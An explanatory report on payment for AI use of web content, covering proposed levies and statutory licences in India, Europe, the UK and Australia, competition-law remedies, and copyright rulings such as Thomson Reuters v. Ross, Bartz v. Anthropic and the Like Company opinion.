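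SPUR is only a limited answer to this. The Irish Times' *UK media groups unite to tackle AI 'scraping' of journalism* (2026) reports that its founders included the BBC, the Financial Times and Sky News. It expanded in June to 36 publishers and affiliated organisations. But SPUR's *Frequently asked questions* states that it is "not a collective licensing organisation" and that members keep control of their own commercial relationships, so a local newspaper could join and still need its own negotiator. SPUR also covers only journalism for now, so the gardener couldn't join.

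Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that his "dream" was for all AI companies to make deals with all news publishers, "at least at a base layer". Organising publishers for this could raise competition-law problems. Impress pointed out that rivals who share traffic data could breach the law, and a joint refusal to supply Google until it paid would more obviously risk a breach.

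### Asking millions of operators

Nobody could negotiate individually with every website, but asking for consent takes much less work. Google could ask every Search Console user the same question at once and treat no reply as a refusal.

A request for consent would never reach some operators. Some have abandoned their sites, some have died and many don't use Search Console. An AI start-up would have more trouble reaching operators than Google, because it has no such dashboard. An opt-in would exclude all the unreached operators' pages from training, including old forums whose owners would have been happy to help. An opt-out would make the opposite mistake and include pages from people who would have refused. A survey of operators who have never changed the setting would show which mistake is more common.

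### Wanting both visitors and a fee

In *The Tiger Awakes*, the law firm Steptoe contrasted the old exchange, in which search engines crawled sites and sent them visitors, with AI Overviews and AI Mode, which it called "more of a one-way street". On that description, publishers can ask for both prominent links and payment without charging Google twice, because visits from ordinary results compensate them for the listing and a fee would compensate them for the AI use.

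The separation is less clear when an AI answer links to its sources, because the use Google would pay for also brings some visits. A sensible price would account for those visits. Publishers want Google to report clicks from each AI feature so they can show what they are losing, but Google could use the same figures to argue for a discount. If a site gained more visits from AI answers than it lost, the fair fee for grounding might be zero.

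### What one refusal achieves

Publishers concede that they have little leverage if they refuse alone. The News Media Association said that Google could substitute other content if only a few publishers used the controls. Impress said that a publisher that left would lose its place to competitors.

If one of ten sites with similar shortcrust pastry recipes leaves AI Overviews, Google can answer from the other nine, and the site loses any visits its link was bringing. If all ten leave, Google has to pay one of them, rely on what its model has already learned or show ordinary links. Each operator would like the others to leave but does better by staying. A newspaper with the only reporter at a council meeting is in a stronger position, though relatively few people will search for that meeting.

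Under an opt-in, all ten recipe sites would start outside the AI answer without having to coordinate. But the first to accept would have the answer's links to itself, so each would have a reason to accept quickly and for a low price. Requiring consent can therefore lead to a price close to zero even when the ten sites together are worth a lot to Google. The CMA expects its controls to improve publishers' bargaining position, and has said it will watch whether they can secure fair payment. DMG Media hoped for a market but still asked the CMA to start work on a payment rule immediately.

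## The case for payment set by law or by a regulator

Some lawmakers, academics and publishers doubt that a right to refuse will get most website operators a fair price, and want the state to set one. The state could create a statutory licence, which lets AI companies use works without asking in return for a payment that the law or an official body sets. It could also impose a levy, which charges companies a share of their revenue whether or not they used any particular page. Or a competition regulator could let the two sides negotiate and step in over the price if they cannot agree.

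A right to refuse won't raise the price for publishers who feel unable to leave AI Overviews, a problem several respondents described to the CMA. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen thought Google's bargaining power had undermined the EU's right for press publishers. They told the CMA that an opt-out would fail too and that the UK needed a mandatory licensing scheme.

One payment into a common pool would also avoid the millions of separate deals whose cost Google gives as a reason for free training.

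### India's compulsory licence

India has the most detailed government plan. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that an eight-member committee, appointed by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade in April 2025, set out the plan in a working paper that December. The committee considered free exceptions with and without an opt-out, voluntary licensing, and extended collective licensing, in which a collecting society's licence also covers owners who never joined. AI Spectrum India's *DPIIT publishes first part of working paper on AI-copyright interface* reports that the committee found fault with all of them. The committee argued that free use would weaken the incentive to create and eventually leave the world with too little human-made content. According to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright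 license and royalties for GenAI training*, it also thought a free exception would leave smaller creators in particular with little control or pay.

The committee would give AI developers a blanket licence to train on any copyright work they can lawfully access. Developers would pay a percentage of their global revenue, but only once they had commercialised a model, according to BestMediaInfo's *DPIIT pushes deadline for AI and copyright feedback to February 6*. A government-appointed committee would set the percentage, and Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026) adds that courts could review it. A new central body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money, and copyright societies would distribute it.

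The law firm Fox Mandal noted in *AI Training* (2025) that website operators could not withhold their work. Because access must be lawful, a paywall would probably still keep developers out, but it would also keep out most readers.

*One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the plan, points out that only registered works would earn royalties. The gardener would automatically lose the right to refuse, but would be paid only after finding the scheme and registering. Many owners of small sites would probably never do so.

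Accounts of the plan differ on whether the percentage applies to profit, as the critique describes it, or to global revenue, as BestMediaInfo reported. The difference matters because many AI developers have spent more than they earned. A company with $10 billion in sales and $12 billion in costs would owe $100 million at 1% of revenue and nothing at 1% of profit.

It is also unclear how much the licence would help sites that lose visitors to AI answers. BananaIP's *Gen AI, Copyrights, and Hybrid Licensing in India* describes it as covering training "and related activities". If that phrase excludes grounding, an operator would earn nothing extra when a search product retrieves its page and answers the user's question itself.

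The plan has since stalled. The government extended its consultation to 6 February 2026. The committee had promised a second paper, on the copyright status of AI output, within two months of the first. In October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had still not prepared it.

On 24 July, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI and took the provisional view that OpenAI's training on its articles was lawful. Justice Amit Bansal wrote that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it needed licences from multiple sources, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. That is a reason to avoid thousands of negotiations, which the committee's single licence would also do. But if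 developers may already train for free, they would get nothing in return for paying the royalty, and it would look more like a tax, as the title of Scaria's *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* (2026) suggests. Parliament could still pass it, but would have to defend it as a way of supporting creators.

### European proposals

Many European countries already have a broadly similar levy. Makers and importers of copying devices and blank storage media pay a charge to compensate for private copying, and collecting societies share out the proceeds without anyone tracking which songs each buyer copies.

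Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia proposed a statutory licence for AI in *The Forgotten Creator* (2024). Developers could train commercial models without permission, and authors would get a right to payment, managed by collecting societies, that they could not sign away. Because the right would belong to authors, a newspaper's reporters could claim a share even if their contracts gave the newspaper all their other rights. The gardener could claim as the author of the pages. An operator who publishes only other people's writing might get nothing, even if the site had lost most of its visitors to AI answers.

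In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023), Martin Senftleben proposes a levy on what AI systems produce. Companies offering systems whose output can replace human literary and artistic work would pay a share of their revenue, and collecting societies would put it into social and cultural funds for human authors. Senftleben chooses output because a charge on training in Europe would encourage developers to train elsewhere, whereas a charge on output would apply to every company that sells in Europe. Nobody would have to prove that a model had learned from a particular page. The levy could also coexist with a right to refuse training, since a company would owe the same amount whether or not anyone refused.

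The drawback for website operators is that they might never receive the money. A fund for literature and art could reasonably decide that a novelist has a better claim than the publisher of a web page on pruning, however often AI models use that page.

The European Parliament has asked for payment but not for a compulsory licence. In *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, Nicola Lucchi argued that the EU's text and data mining exceptions fit generative AI poorly, and called for fair payment, opt-outs that work the same way across the EU and more disclosure by developers. In March 2026 the Parliament adopted a resolution that also sought fair payment but rejected a global licence that would let companies train on everything for a flat fee. That rejection would rule out a plan much like India's. The resolution isn't binding, and only the European Commission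 can propose the legislation.

### What a 1% levy would pay

How much each website receives from a levy depends heavily on how the money is shared. For example, a 1% levy on an AI company with annual revenue of $10 billion would raise $100 million a year. If a million websites shared it equally, each would get $100, which might pay for a small site's hosting.

A $100 million fund split equally among a million sites would pay each one $100, but a million sites is only a small part of the web. With 100 million claimants, each would get $1, and sending the money could cost more than that. Equal shares would also reward fraud, because someone who registered a thousand of the million sites, all nearly empty, would collect about $100,000.

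Splitting the money by use would pay nothing to sites that no AI product draws on. Suppose that 1,000 large sites supply 60% of the pages a company retrieves for its answers and the other 999,000 supply the rest. The average payments would then be:

| How the $100 million is split | Each of the 1,000 most-used sites | Each of the other 999,000 sites |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equally | $100 | $100 |
| By use | $60,000 | about $40 |
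| Half equally, half by use | $30,050 | about $70 |

A use-based split would cost a typical small site $60 a year and bring a typical large one $59,900, so newspapers would have a strong reason to lobby for it, while people who run small gardening sites would hardly notice the loss. Companies can count retrievals for grounding but have no equivalent count for training, so a training levy would need another measure of each site's contribution.

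Which revenue the levy covers could matter more than the rate or the split. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025. A 1% levy on all of that revenue would raise over $4 billion, 40 times as much as in the example. Google would surely object that most of this money comes from advertising, not AI, but there is no obvious way to separate the two because AI Overviews appear on the same results pages as search adverts.

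### Terms set by a competition regulator

In the UK, the CMA's June 2026 rules let publishers opt out but, as Steptoe pointed out, do not include a payment mechanism. The consumer group Which? (2026) joined DMG Media in asking for faster work on fair terms, although the group's own priorities were data sharing, fair ranking and Google's distribution agreements.

In January, the CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would monitor its first measures for 12 months before deciding whether to act on fair and reasonable terms for publishers. In May, Google announced that it would build more AI into Search. The CMA said in its June decision that it would, if needed, bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value between Google and publishers".

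That commits the CMA to very little, and the evidence will take time to arrive. Google has nine months from 3 June to make all the required changes, though the CMA expects important parts of the controls sooner. If the 12 months also run from June, the CMA will have seen the full controls working for only about three months by the end of that period.

Neither of the CMA's later steps on Google Search makes Google pay publishers. In June it introduced rules on fair ranking and data sharing, according to *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (Saran, 2026). In September it updated its proposals for letting people choose a search provider on Android phones and in Chrome (CMA, 2026).

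The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives the CMA a way to set a price. The CMA could first require Google to trade on fair and reasonable terms. If Google broke that requirement and then broke an order enforcing it, the CMA could use a "final offer mechanism", in which Google and the publisher would each submit payment terms and the CMA would have to choose one of the two offers.

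This discourages extreme bids. Suppose the CMA thinks a newspaper's content is worth £5 million a year and Google offers £1 million. If the newspaper asks for £7 million, it will probably win, but if it asks for £20 million, it may have to accept Google's figure. Google would pay the newspaper directly, with no pool or common rate, and the newspaper could still opt out. The gardener could also opt out, but would find it hard to bring such a case alone.

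The mechanism would also apply only to companies that the CMA has designated as having strategic market status, meaning entrenched market power and a strategic position in a digital activity. Google has that status in search. By June 2026 the CMA had opened investigations under this regime only into Google, Apple and Microsoft. But the News Media Association also wants the government to publicly back the CMA in regulating Meta over its new AI scraping terms, according to *Meta ‘holding publishers over a barrel’, says News Media Association chief* (Brooker, 2026).

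The government could legislate for every AI company at once, but by October it had not said what regulatory action it intended to take. That month, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, asked the minister in a letter what the government was doing to support collective licensing for smaller creators (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

### What payment for news achieved

For several years, governments have been trying to make platforms pay for news. The results give some idea of what a right to payment is worth when publishers depend on the company that has to pay.

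In France, Google agreed in 2021 to pay a group of 121 publications $76 million over three years under the EU press publishers' right, according to documents that Reuters saw. The annual fees ranged from $1.3 million for *Le Monde* to $13,741 for a local paper, *La Voix de la Haute-Marne*. The two sides later renegotiated the deal. The French competition authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 for failing to negotiate in good faith, and another €250 million in 2024, partly because Google had trained its Bard chatbot on publishers' content without telling them. The fines went to the state rather than to the publishers. In Germany, Corint Media asked Google for €420 million for 2022 and settled in 2023 for €3.2 million a year.

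Davies and Cohen have a point about how weak a right to payment is when no price is set. French publishers did better once a regulator was prepared to punish Google, but the sums they received were still small compared with the fines.

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 let the government designate a platform, which would then have to bargain with news publishers and accept final-offer arbitration if talks failed. The threat of designation was enough to get Google and Meta to sign deals estimated to be worth more than A$200 million a year. But the terms were mostly secret, and publishers with annual revenue below A$150,000 generally couldn't use the code. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals, reportedly worth about A$70 million a year.

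Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required large platforms carrying news to bargain with publishers. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, so the law no longer applied to it. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that the country's news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms. Google continued to carry news and agreed to pay C$100 million a year, less than the C$172 million the government had estimated under its draft rules. A nonprofit distributes the money largely according to how many journalists each outlet employs, with at most 7% going to the public broadcaster and 30% to other broadcasters.

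Under the Canadian law, a platform without news owed nothing, so Meta could avoid paying by removing news. In December 2024, Australia's government announced a successor to the code, the News Bargaining Incentive, intended to close that gap. Large platforms would face a charge whether or not they carried news, and could reduce it by paying publishers.

If Google owed a fee each time an AI Overview used a British page, it could save money by using fewer British pages. A levy on revenue removes that incentive, even if the proceeds are later divided among sites according to use, because retrieving fewer pages doesn't reduce the total bill. Google could still threaten to withdraw the product from the country, but it would then lose the revenue it earns there.

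None of the news schemes would have paid the gardener, because they were designed for journalism. Their eligibility rules make them easier to administer. Extending the schemes to the whole web would mean deciding whether a recipe collection, a support forum and a shop's product pages all deserve payment.

### Giving up the right to refuse

Australia's government has also been considering payment for AI training. It ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025, and in July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said using Australian work without the artist's control was "theft". Two months later, *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (Information Age, 2026) reported that ministers were considering letting companies train on local content.

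The government has not released a bill. Rightsholders understand that the options include a safe harbour, which would protect AI developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or reached a set number of deals. In an October letter to Albanese, published by the News Media Alliance (2026), a large group of rightsholder organisations objected that this would let developers take content without permission, lower the price of licences and destroy the voluntary market. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which also understood that statutory licensing was under consideration, warned that creators would get only a tiny fraction of what their work is worth. A former chair of Australia's competition regulator prefers negotiation or court action and has warned of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright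 reforms* (2026).

Rightsholders are right that a statutory rate can lower the price of scarce content, because it sets a maximum as well as a minimum. If the law lets Google use a newspaper's archive for £10,000, Google has no reason to offer £1 million for it. A gardener whose pages Google can easily replace gives up much less bargaining power and gains a payment that negotiation was unlikely to produce.

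Some operators, such as someone running a forum for people with a rare illness, would refuse to let their content be used for training at any price. The only remedy for them is a right to leave the scheme.

If operators could leave the scheme, the owners of the most valuable archives would opt out and negotiate their own deals, and AI companies would resent paying a levy for a pool without them. Lawmakers could reduce the levy as sites withdrew, but small sites would then be paid less because large ones had left.

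Requiring a set number of deals would help small sites less. A company that had to reach 50 deals would want the 50 cheapest or most useful to it, and could then use everyone else's work without paying. If the rule set a minimum total payment instead, a few deals with large publishers might satisfy it.

### Setting the rate and protecting small developers

Officials would have little evidence on which to base a rate. Corint Media's original claim was about 130 times what it accepted from Google, and neither figure came from a competitive market. India's plan would let companies and creators challenge the rate in court, but judges would also lack market prices to compare it with. Voluntary deals could supply a benchmark, but a compulsory licence would discourage companies from making more. A government could start with a low rate and revise it as companies reported how they used content, but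 both sides would lobby over every revision.

If the money is divided according to use, large owners would probably receive most of it. Lawmakers could set aside a minimum for small sites or cap payments to large ones, as Canada did for broadcasters. Both measures would make payments reflect the AI company's use less closely, which is easier to defend if the purpose is to keep a variety of sites going than if it is to pay owners what they are owed.

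A revenue share would spare start-ups a large fixed fee, but the same percentage would burden some companies more than others. A 1% levy would take about 3% of the profit of a company with a 30% profit margin and 20% of the profit of one with a 5% margin. A company making a loss would have to find the money elsewhere. Exempting the first few hundred million dollars of revenue would protect most small developers and barely reduce what Google pays.

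## Does copyright law already require payment for training?

If copyright law already required AI companies to pay for training, website operators would have much less need for a levy or a statutory licence. By December 2026, neither the US Supreme Court nor the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on the question. US judges have disagreed about it, and an adviser to the Court of Justice thinks EU law generally allows training on open pages unless the operator has refused. UK law is stricter in principle but hardly applies to models trained abroad.

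Copyright law seldom requires payment directly. It lets an author forbid copying, and the author gets money if a court awards damages or a developer buys a licence to avoid being sued. The legal question is therefore whether a developer needs permission to copy work for training.

### Fair use and a crawled website

US law lets people copy without permission when the copying is a fair use. Judges weigh four factors, with no set formula for combining them: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market or value.

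To assess the purpose of the copying, a judge asks whether the copy serves a new aim and whether the defendant makes money from it. An AI developer can argue that it copied the gardener's pages to teach a model how language works, whereas the gardener wrote them to give advice on pruning. The gardener can reply that the finished product also gives pruning advice. The developer's argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation for licensing a picture based on a photographer's portrait of the singer Prince. A new style or message now counts for less if the copy competes for the same commercial use as the original.

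The nature of the work favours the developer, because factual writing gets less protection than fiction and the gardener has already published the pages. The amount copied seems to count against the developer, since a crawler takes everything on the page. But in 2015 the federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan whole books for a search tool that showed readers only snippets. It did so because the tool needed the full text and the snippets didn't replace the book. A developer whose model rarely repeats its training text can make a similar argument.

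Market effect causes the most disagreement. The gardener doesn't sell the pages, so a model can't reduce sales, though it may reduce visits and the advertising income they bring. The gardener could also claim a lost licence fee, but that argument is circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the law requires a licence. The New York appeals court therefore counts lost fees only where a licensing market already exists or is likely to develop. Each training deal an AI company signs makes such a market easier to prove, which gives the company a reason to describe its payments as being for something else, such as access to an archive.

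### A legal database and its competitor

On 29 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled in a case about AI training. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Ross trained it on material drawn from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*, Thomson Reuters argued that Ross got the content through the company LegalEase after being refused a licence. In February 2025, a trial judge found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence, the ABA Journal reported.

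The appeals court agreed. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found the headnotes original enough for protection, although Thomson Reuters tells its editors to keep them to 800 characters where possible. It also found that Ross had used them for a "highly similar purpose", hoping to become a direct competitor. The ruling on originality offers a gardener some encouragement, since a short, well-chosen explanation of facts that anyone may use can still be protected.

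*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) interprets the decision much more broadly, as ruling out fair use wherever a market for training data exists or is emerging. That interpretation would greatly benefit publishers, but it goes well beyond the court's own summary of its holding, which relies on similar purpose and direct competition. Ross's tool found existing judgments and didn't write answers. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expected litigants to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

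Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) sided with rightsholders, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. The ruling should help website operators most where an AI product does the same job as their site. A recipe site's operator could plausibly argue this about AI Overviews, but would have more trouble arguing it about a general model that also writes software and translates letters.

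### Two rulings on books

In June 2025, two judges of the federal court in northern California ruled two days apart on AI models trained on books. Both found the training highly transformative, meaning it gave the copies a new purpose, but they disagreed about the harm it might do to authors.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its Claude models on books was fair use. The authors who sued had complained that Claude would produce competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competition. He also held that buying printed books and scanning them was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from the more than seven million pirated copies it had downloaded.

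Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills. Mills treats it as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, but it is a much better benchmark for piracy, because Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. The settlement released past claims and gave Anthropic no licence for future training.

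Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but wrote that the 13 authors who sued had made the wrong arguments. He considered market dilution the most promising argument, which they had hardly developed. A model trained on books can produce so many competing books that people buy fewer of the originals, even if none of the new ones copies a sentence. In Chhabria's example, a celebrated biography of Lyndon Johnson would keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies would sell fewer copies, and fewer people would write them. On this reasoning, training without permission would often be illegal if the authors proved the harm.

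The market dilution theory fits common how-to pages rather well, since a chatbot can write a new pruning guide for anyone who asks. It is also a response to Google's point that no single site matters, because judges assessing market harm ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, so they needn't look at the gardener's site alone.

But the gardener would have to show that training caused the loss. Visits might have fallen because a search product retrieved the page and summarised it, or because other people filled the web with AI-written gardening advice. Chhabria also refused to count lost training fees as harm because he considered this circular. A ruling based on dilution would therefore need evidence about readers and income.

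### Why the book cases may not carry over

Under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could have bought the books instead of pirating them, then trained on them without paying more than the price of a copy. Copying an open web page costs nothing, so by the same reasoning its operator gets nothing unless the developer got around a paywall or some other barrier.

The owner of a US work has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement. Owners can get statutory damages only if they registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication. These damages run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The *Bartz* settlement covered only registered books.

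Most hobby sites have surely never registered anything. A gardener who registered now and won could claim only actual losses and the developer's profits from the copying, and both might be close to nothing for one site. Newspapers are better placed because the Copyright Office has let news sites register a month of updates together since 2024, so a publisher with a legal department can preserve its claims at modest cost.

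### The New York Times and the US government

The case most relevant to web pages is the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023. The complaint included long passages of Times articles that ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word, and alleged that OpenAI had taken much of its training text from Common Crawl. Other news organisations and authors have brought similar claims in the same New York court.

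In September 2026, Microsoft asked for judgment that training on books and news is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. News publishers opposed OpenAI and Microsoft's motions in October, arguing that the companies wanted a world in which they could freely copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

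*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert claims over 10.8 million works and were waiting for a ruling in early November. If each work qualified for a separate award, the statutory minimum would total $8.1 billion, which is one reason to expect a settlement if the publishers win on fair use. OpenAI quoted several outside briefs that criticize the market dilution theory, which suggests that developers take the theory seriously.

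The US government has backed both sides at different times. In May 2025 the Copyright Office, which advises Congress, released a pre-publication report concluding that some generative AI training would be fair use and some would not. Training for research, or for a product whose output can't replace the originals, was likely to qualify. Using huge collections of copyright works commercially to make competing content went beyond fair use, especially where the developer had obtained the works illegally. The Office accepted market dilution as a form of harm. It also thought grounding was less likely than training to be transformative, because a grounded answer may summarise a retrieved article for someone who would otherwise have read it.

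The Office preferred to let voluntary licensing develop rather than recommend a compulsory payment. It suggested that lawmakers consider extended collective licensing for kinds of work where the market failed.

The Justice Department has since sided with the developers, telling the judge in the New York case that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Neither the brief nor the Office's report binds the court. In the Google search case, the department had complained that publishers couldn't keep their pages out of Google's search models. The two positions are compatible because a company can have a copyright defence and still misuse a monopoly.

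### Suits over Google's AI answers

Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, sued Google in September 2025 over AI Overviews, relying mainly on competition law. Its central claim is reciprocal dealing, in which a company uses its power in one market to make a business supply something else. Penske says Google will send it search visitors only if Penske also lets Google use its articles in AI products. Chegg, a US study-help company, had brought a similar case in February 2025.

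In a competition case, the court considers how Google got an article rather than whether Google was free to copy it. A publisher that loses a copyright case because a model took only facts can therefore still argue that Google forced it to hand those facts over. A competition claim doesn't require copyright registration, and a US court triples the damages if the plaintiff wins.

Penske instead has to prove that Google has monopoly power, that Google imposed an exchange on publishers rather than redesigning its own results page, and that this harmed competition as well as Penske. Monopoly power is easier to prove because Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search.

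If Penske won, the court could award it damages or order Google to offer a real choice, but other operators wouldn't automatically get a fee. The reasoning would apply only to companies with power over search traffic like Google's.

### The EU's exception for text and data mining

The EU has no general fair use defence. Training usually requires copying pages into a dataset, which is illegal without permission unless a specific exception applies (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which includes looking for "patterns, trends and correlations". One lets research organisations mine works for scientific purposes even if the owner objects.

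The other exception lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible works unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For online content, the directive gives machine-readable means as the suitable way to do this. Companies that rely on the exception don't have to pay, so a European gardener can sell permission to copy only after reserving the right. A reservation added today probably doesn't affect a copy that someone lawfully made three years ago.

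Courts are still working out what counts as machine-readable. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, accepted both robots.txt and Google-Extended as machine-readable in a November 2026 opinion. He thought a reservation in a site's terms of use might also work if current crawlers could reliably understand it. That would help operators who wrote "no AI training" on a page but never edited robots.txt. In December 2025, a German appeals court ruled against a photographer who relied on a stock photo site's written terms, because nobody had shown that software could have acted on them in 2021.

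The EU's AI Act adds two copyright duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting reservations of rights, and they must publish a summary of their training content. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2026.

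Neither duty requires developers to pay operators. The official template asks large companies to list the top 10% of scraped domains by the amount of content taken. A national newspaper may be on that list, but the gardener's site almost certainly won't be, so the gardener still won't know whether a developer used it. The Act's preamble says that the copyright policy should apply wherever training takes place. But copyright is territorial, so an operator who sues in Europe over training in California faces a harder case than the preamble suggests.

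### Memorised lyrics and retrieved articles

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich regional court ruled largely for GEMA. It held that storing the lyrics in the models counted as copying, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover this because memorising a text goes beyond analysing it. The court also held that showing the lyrics to users infringed copyright. The ruling was open to appeal.

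If higher courts agree, developers will need licences for works that their models memorise. That would favour anyone who owns text that appears on thousands of sites, such as the lyrics of a hit song. No one owns common advice on pruning, and a model is unlikely to have memorised one gardener's wording of it.

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice also came from a website operator. Like Company runs several Hungarian sites that are free to read and funded by advertising. It sued Google over the use of its articles by the Gemini chatbot and Gemini's predecessor, Bard. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025. The company relied on the EU's right for press publishers, which covers online uses of their publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in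 2 ways*.

Advocate General Szpunar delivered the advisory opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considered the two questions about training hypothetical. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in Szpunar's view training was not an "online use" of them anyway. Szpunar added that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar warned that some views on these hypothetical matters were provisional.

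Szpunar was more sympathetic to publishers on grounding. In his view, a chatbot that retrieves an article can infringe the publisher's right if it reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall. It can also infringe if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original, though facts remain free to reuse.

Like Company's example shows how hard this standard is to meet. One of its sites had reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Asked to summarise the article, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, along with public criticism of the plan, none of which was in the article. Szpunar thought the answer probably did not infringe. An answer full of invented details is legally safer for Google than one that follows the article closely, though it is worse for the reader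 and no more useful to the publisher.

Google had also argued that publishers who leave articles open have implicitly agreed to let chatbots use them. Szpunar rejected this, partly because blocking Google's bots can affect a site's place in search results. Yet he also wrote in his opinion that publishers are in a "strong bargaining position", since chatbots need news to answer questions about it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objected that the risk to search traffic leaves publishers in a weak position.

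The judges are still deliberating, and Szpunar's opinion does not bind them. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" dominated by foreign multinationals, without settling who consents or who gets the money. The publishers' right matters less to the gardener than to Like Company because it mainly protects journalistic publications that appear regularly under an editor's control. A hobby site would normally have to rely on ordinary copyright.

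Szpunar also advised the court on a Belgian law that requires platforms to negotiate with press publishers under official supervision. In his view, EU law allows this as long as publishers can still refuse a licence or grant one for free (CJEU, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). If the judges agree, an EU country would struggle to impose a compulsory licence like India's on its press publishers.

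### The UK government's position

A company that trains a commercial model in the UK on protected pages generally needs permission, because the UK's mining exception covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Only 3% of those who answered its online questionnaire supported the proposal, while 88% wanted to require licences in every case. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option, and it hasn't changed the law since.

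British operators have a stronger right than American ones but little opportunity to use it. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for training its image generator on Getty's pictures, but dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court also ruled that the finished model was not an "infringing copy", because it didn't store the pictures. On that reasoning, a developer can train abroad, bring the model to Britain and owe British website operators nothing for the training, though Getty has obtained permission to appeal.

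A law requiring licences would earn operators little unless it closed that gap. Parliament could require companies that sell AI in the UK to show that they respected British copyright wherever they trained their models. But it would then be regulating copying in other countries, and American developers would certainly object.

### What each finding would mean for payment

If courts find training lawful, developers would keep paying for private archives and other material they can't otherwise access, which is already Google's policy. In the US, operators would have no copyright claim over training on open pages and would have to rely on blocking crawlers. In the EU, they could still reserve their rights and offer a licence. Competition claims would remain possible, as would claims over answers that copy an article's wording. Parliaments could still introduce a levy.

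If courts ruled that training without permission is unlawful, developers would make large payments, but probably to few operators. At the US minimum of $750 for every document in Common Crawl's latest release, damages would pass $2 trillion, so courts and developers would have to find another outcome. Registration rules would exclude most of those pages, and the three-year limit on US copyright claims would exclude some older copying. Developers would probably settle with the owners who could afford to sue and leave small operators' pages out of the next model. To keep using millions of small sites, developers would need a collective licence or a new law, and the sites' owners would have bargaining power for the first time.

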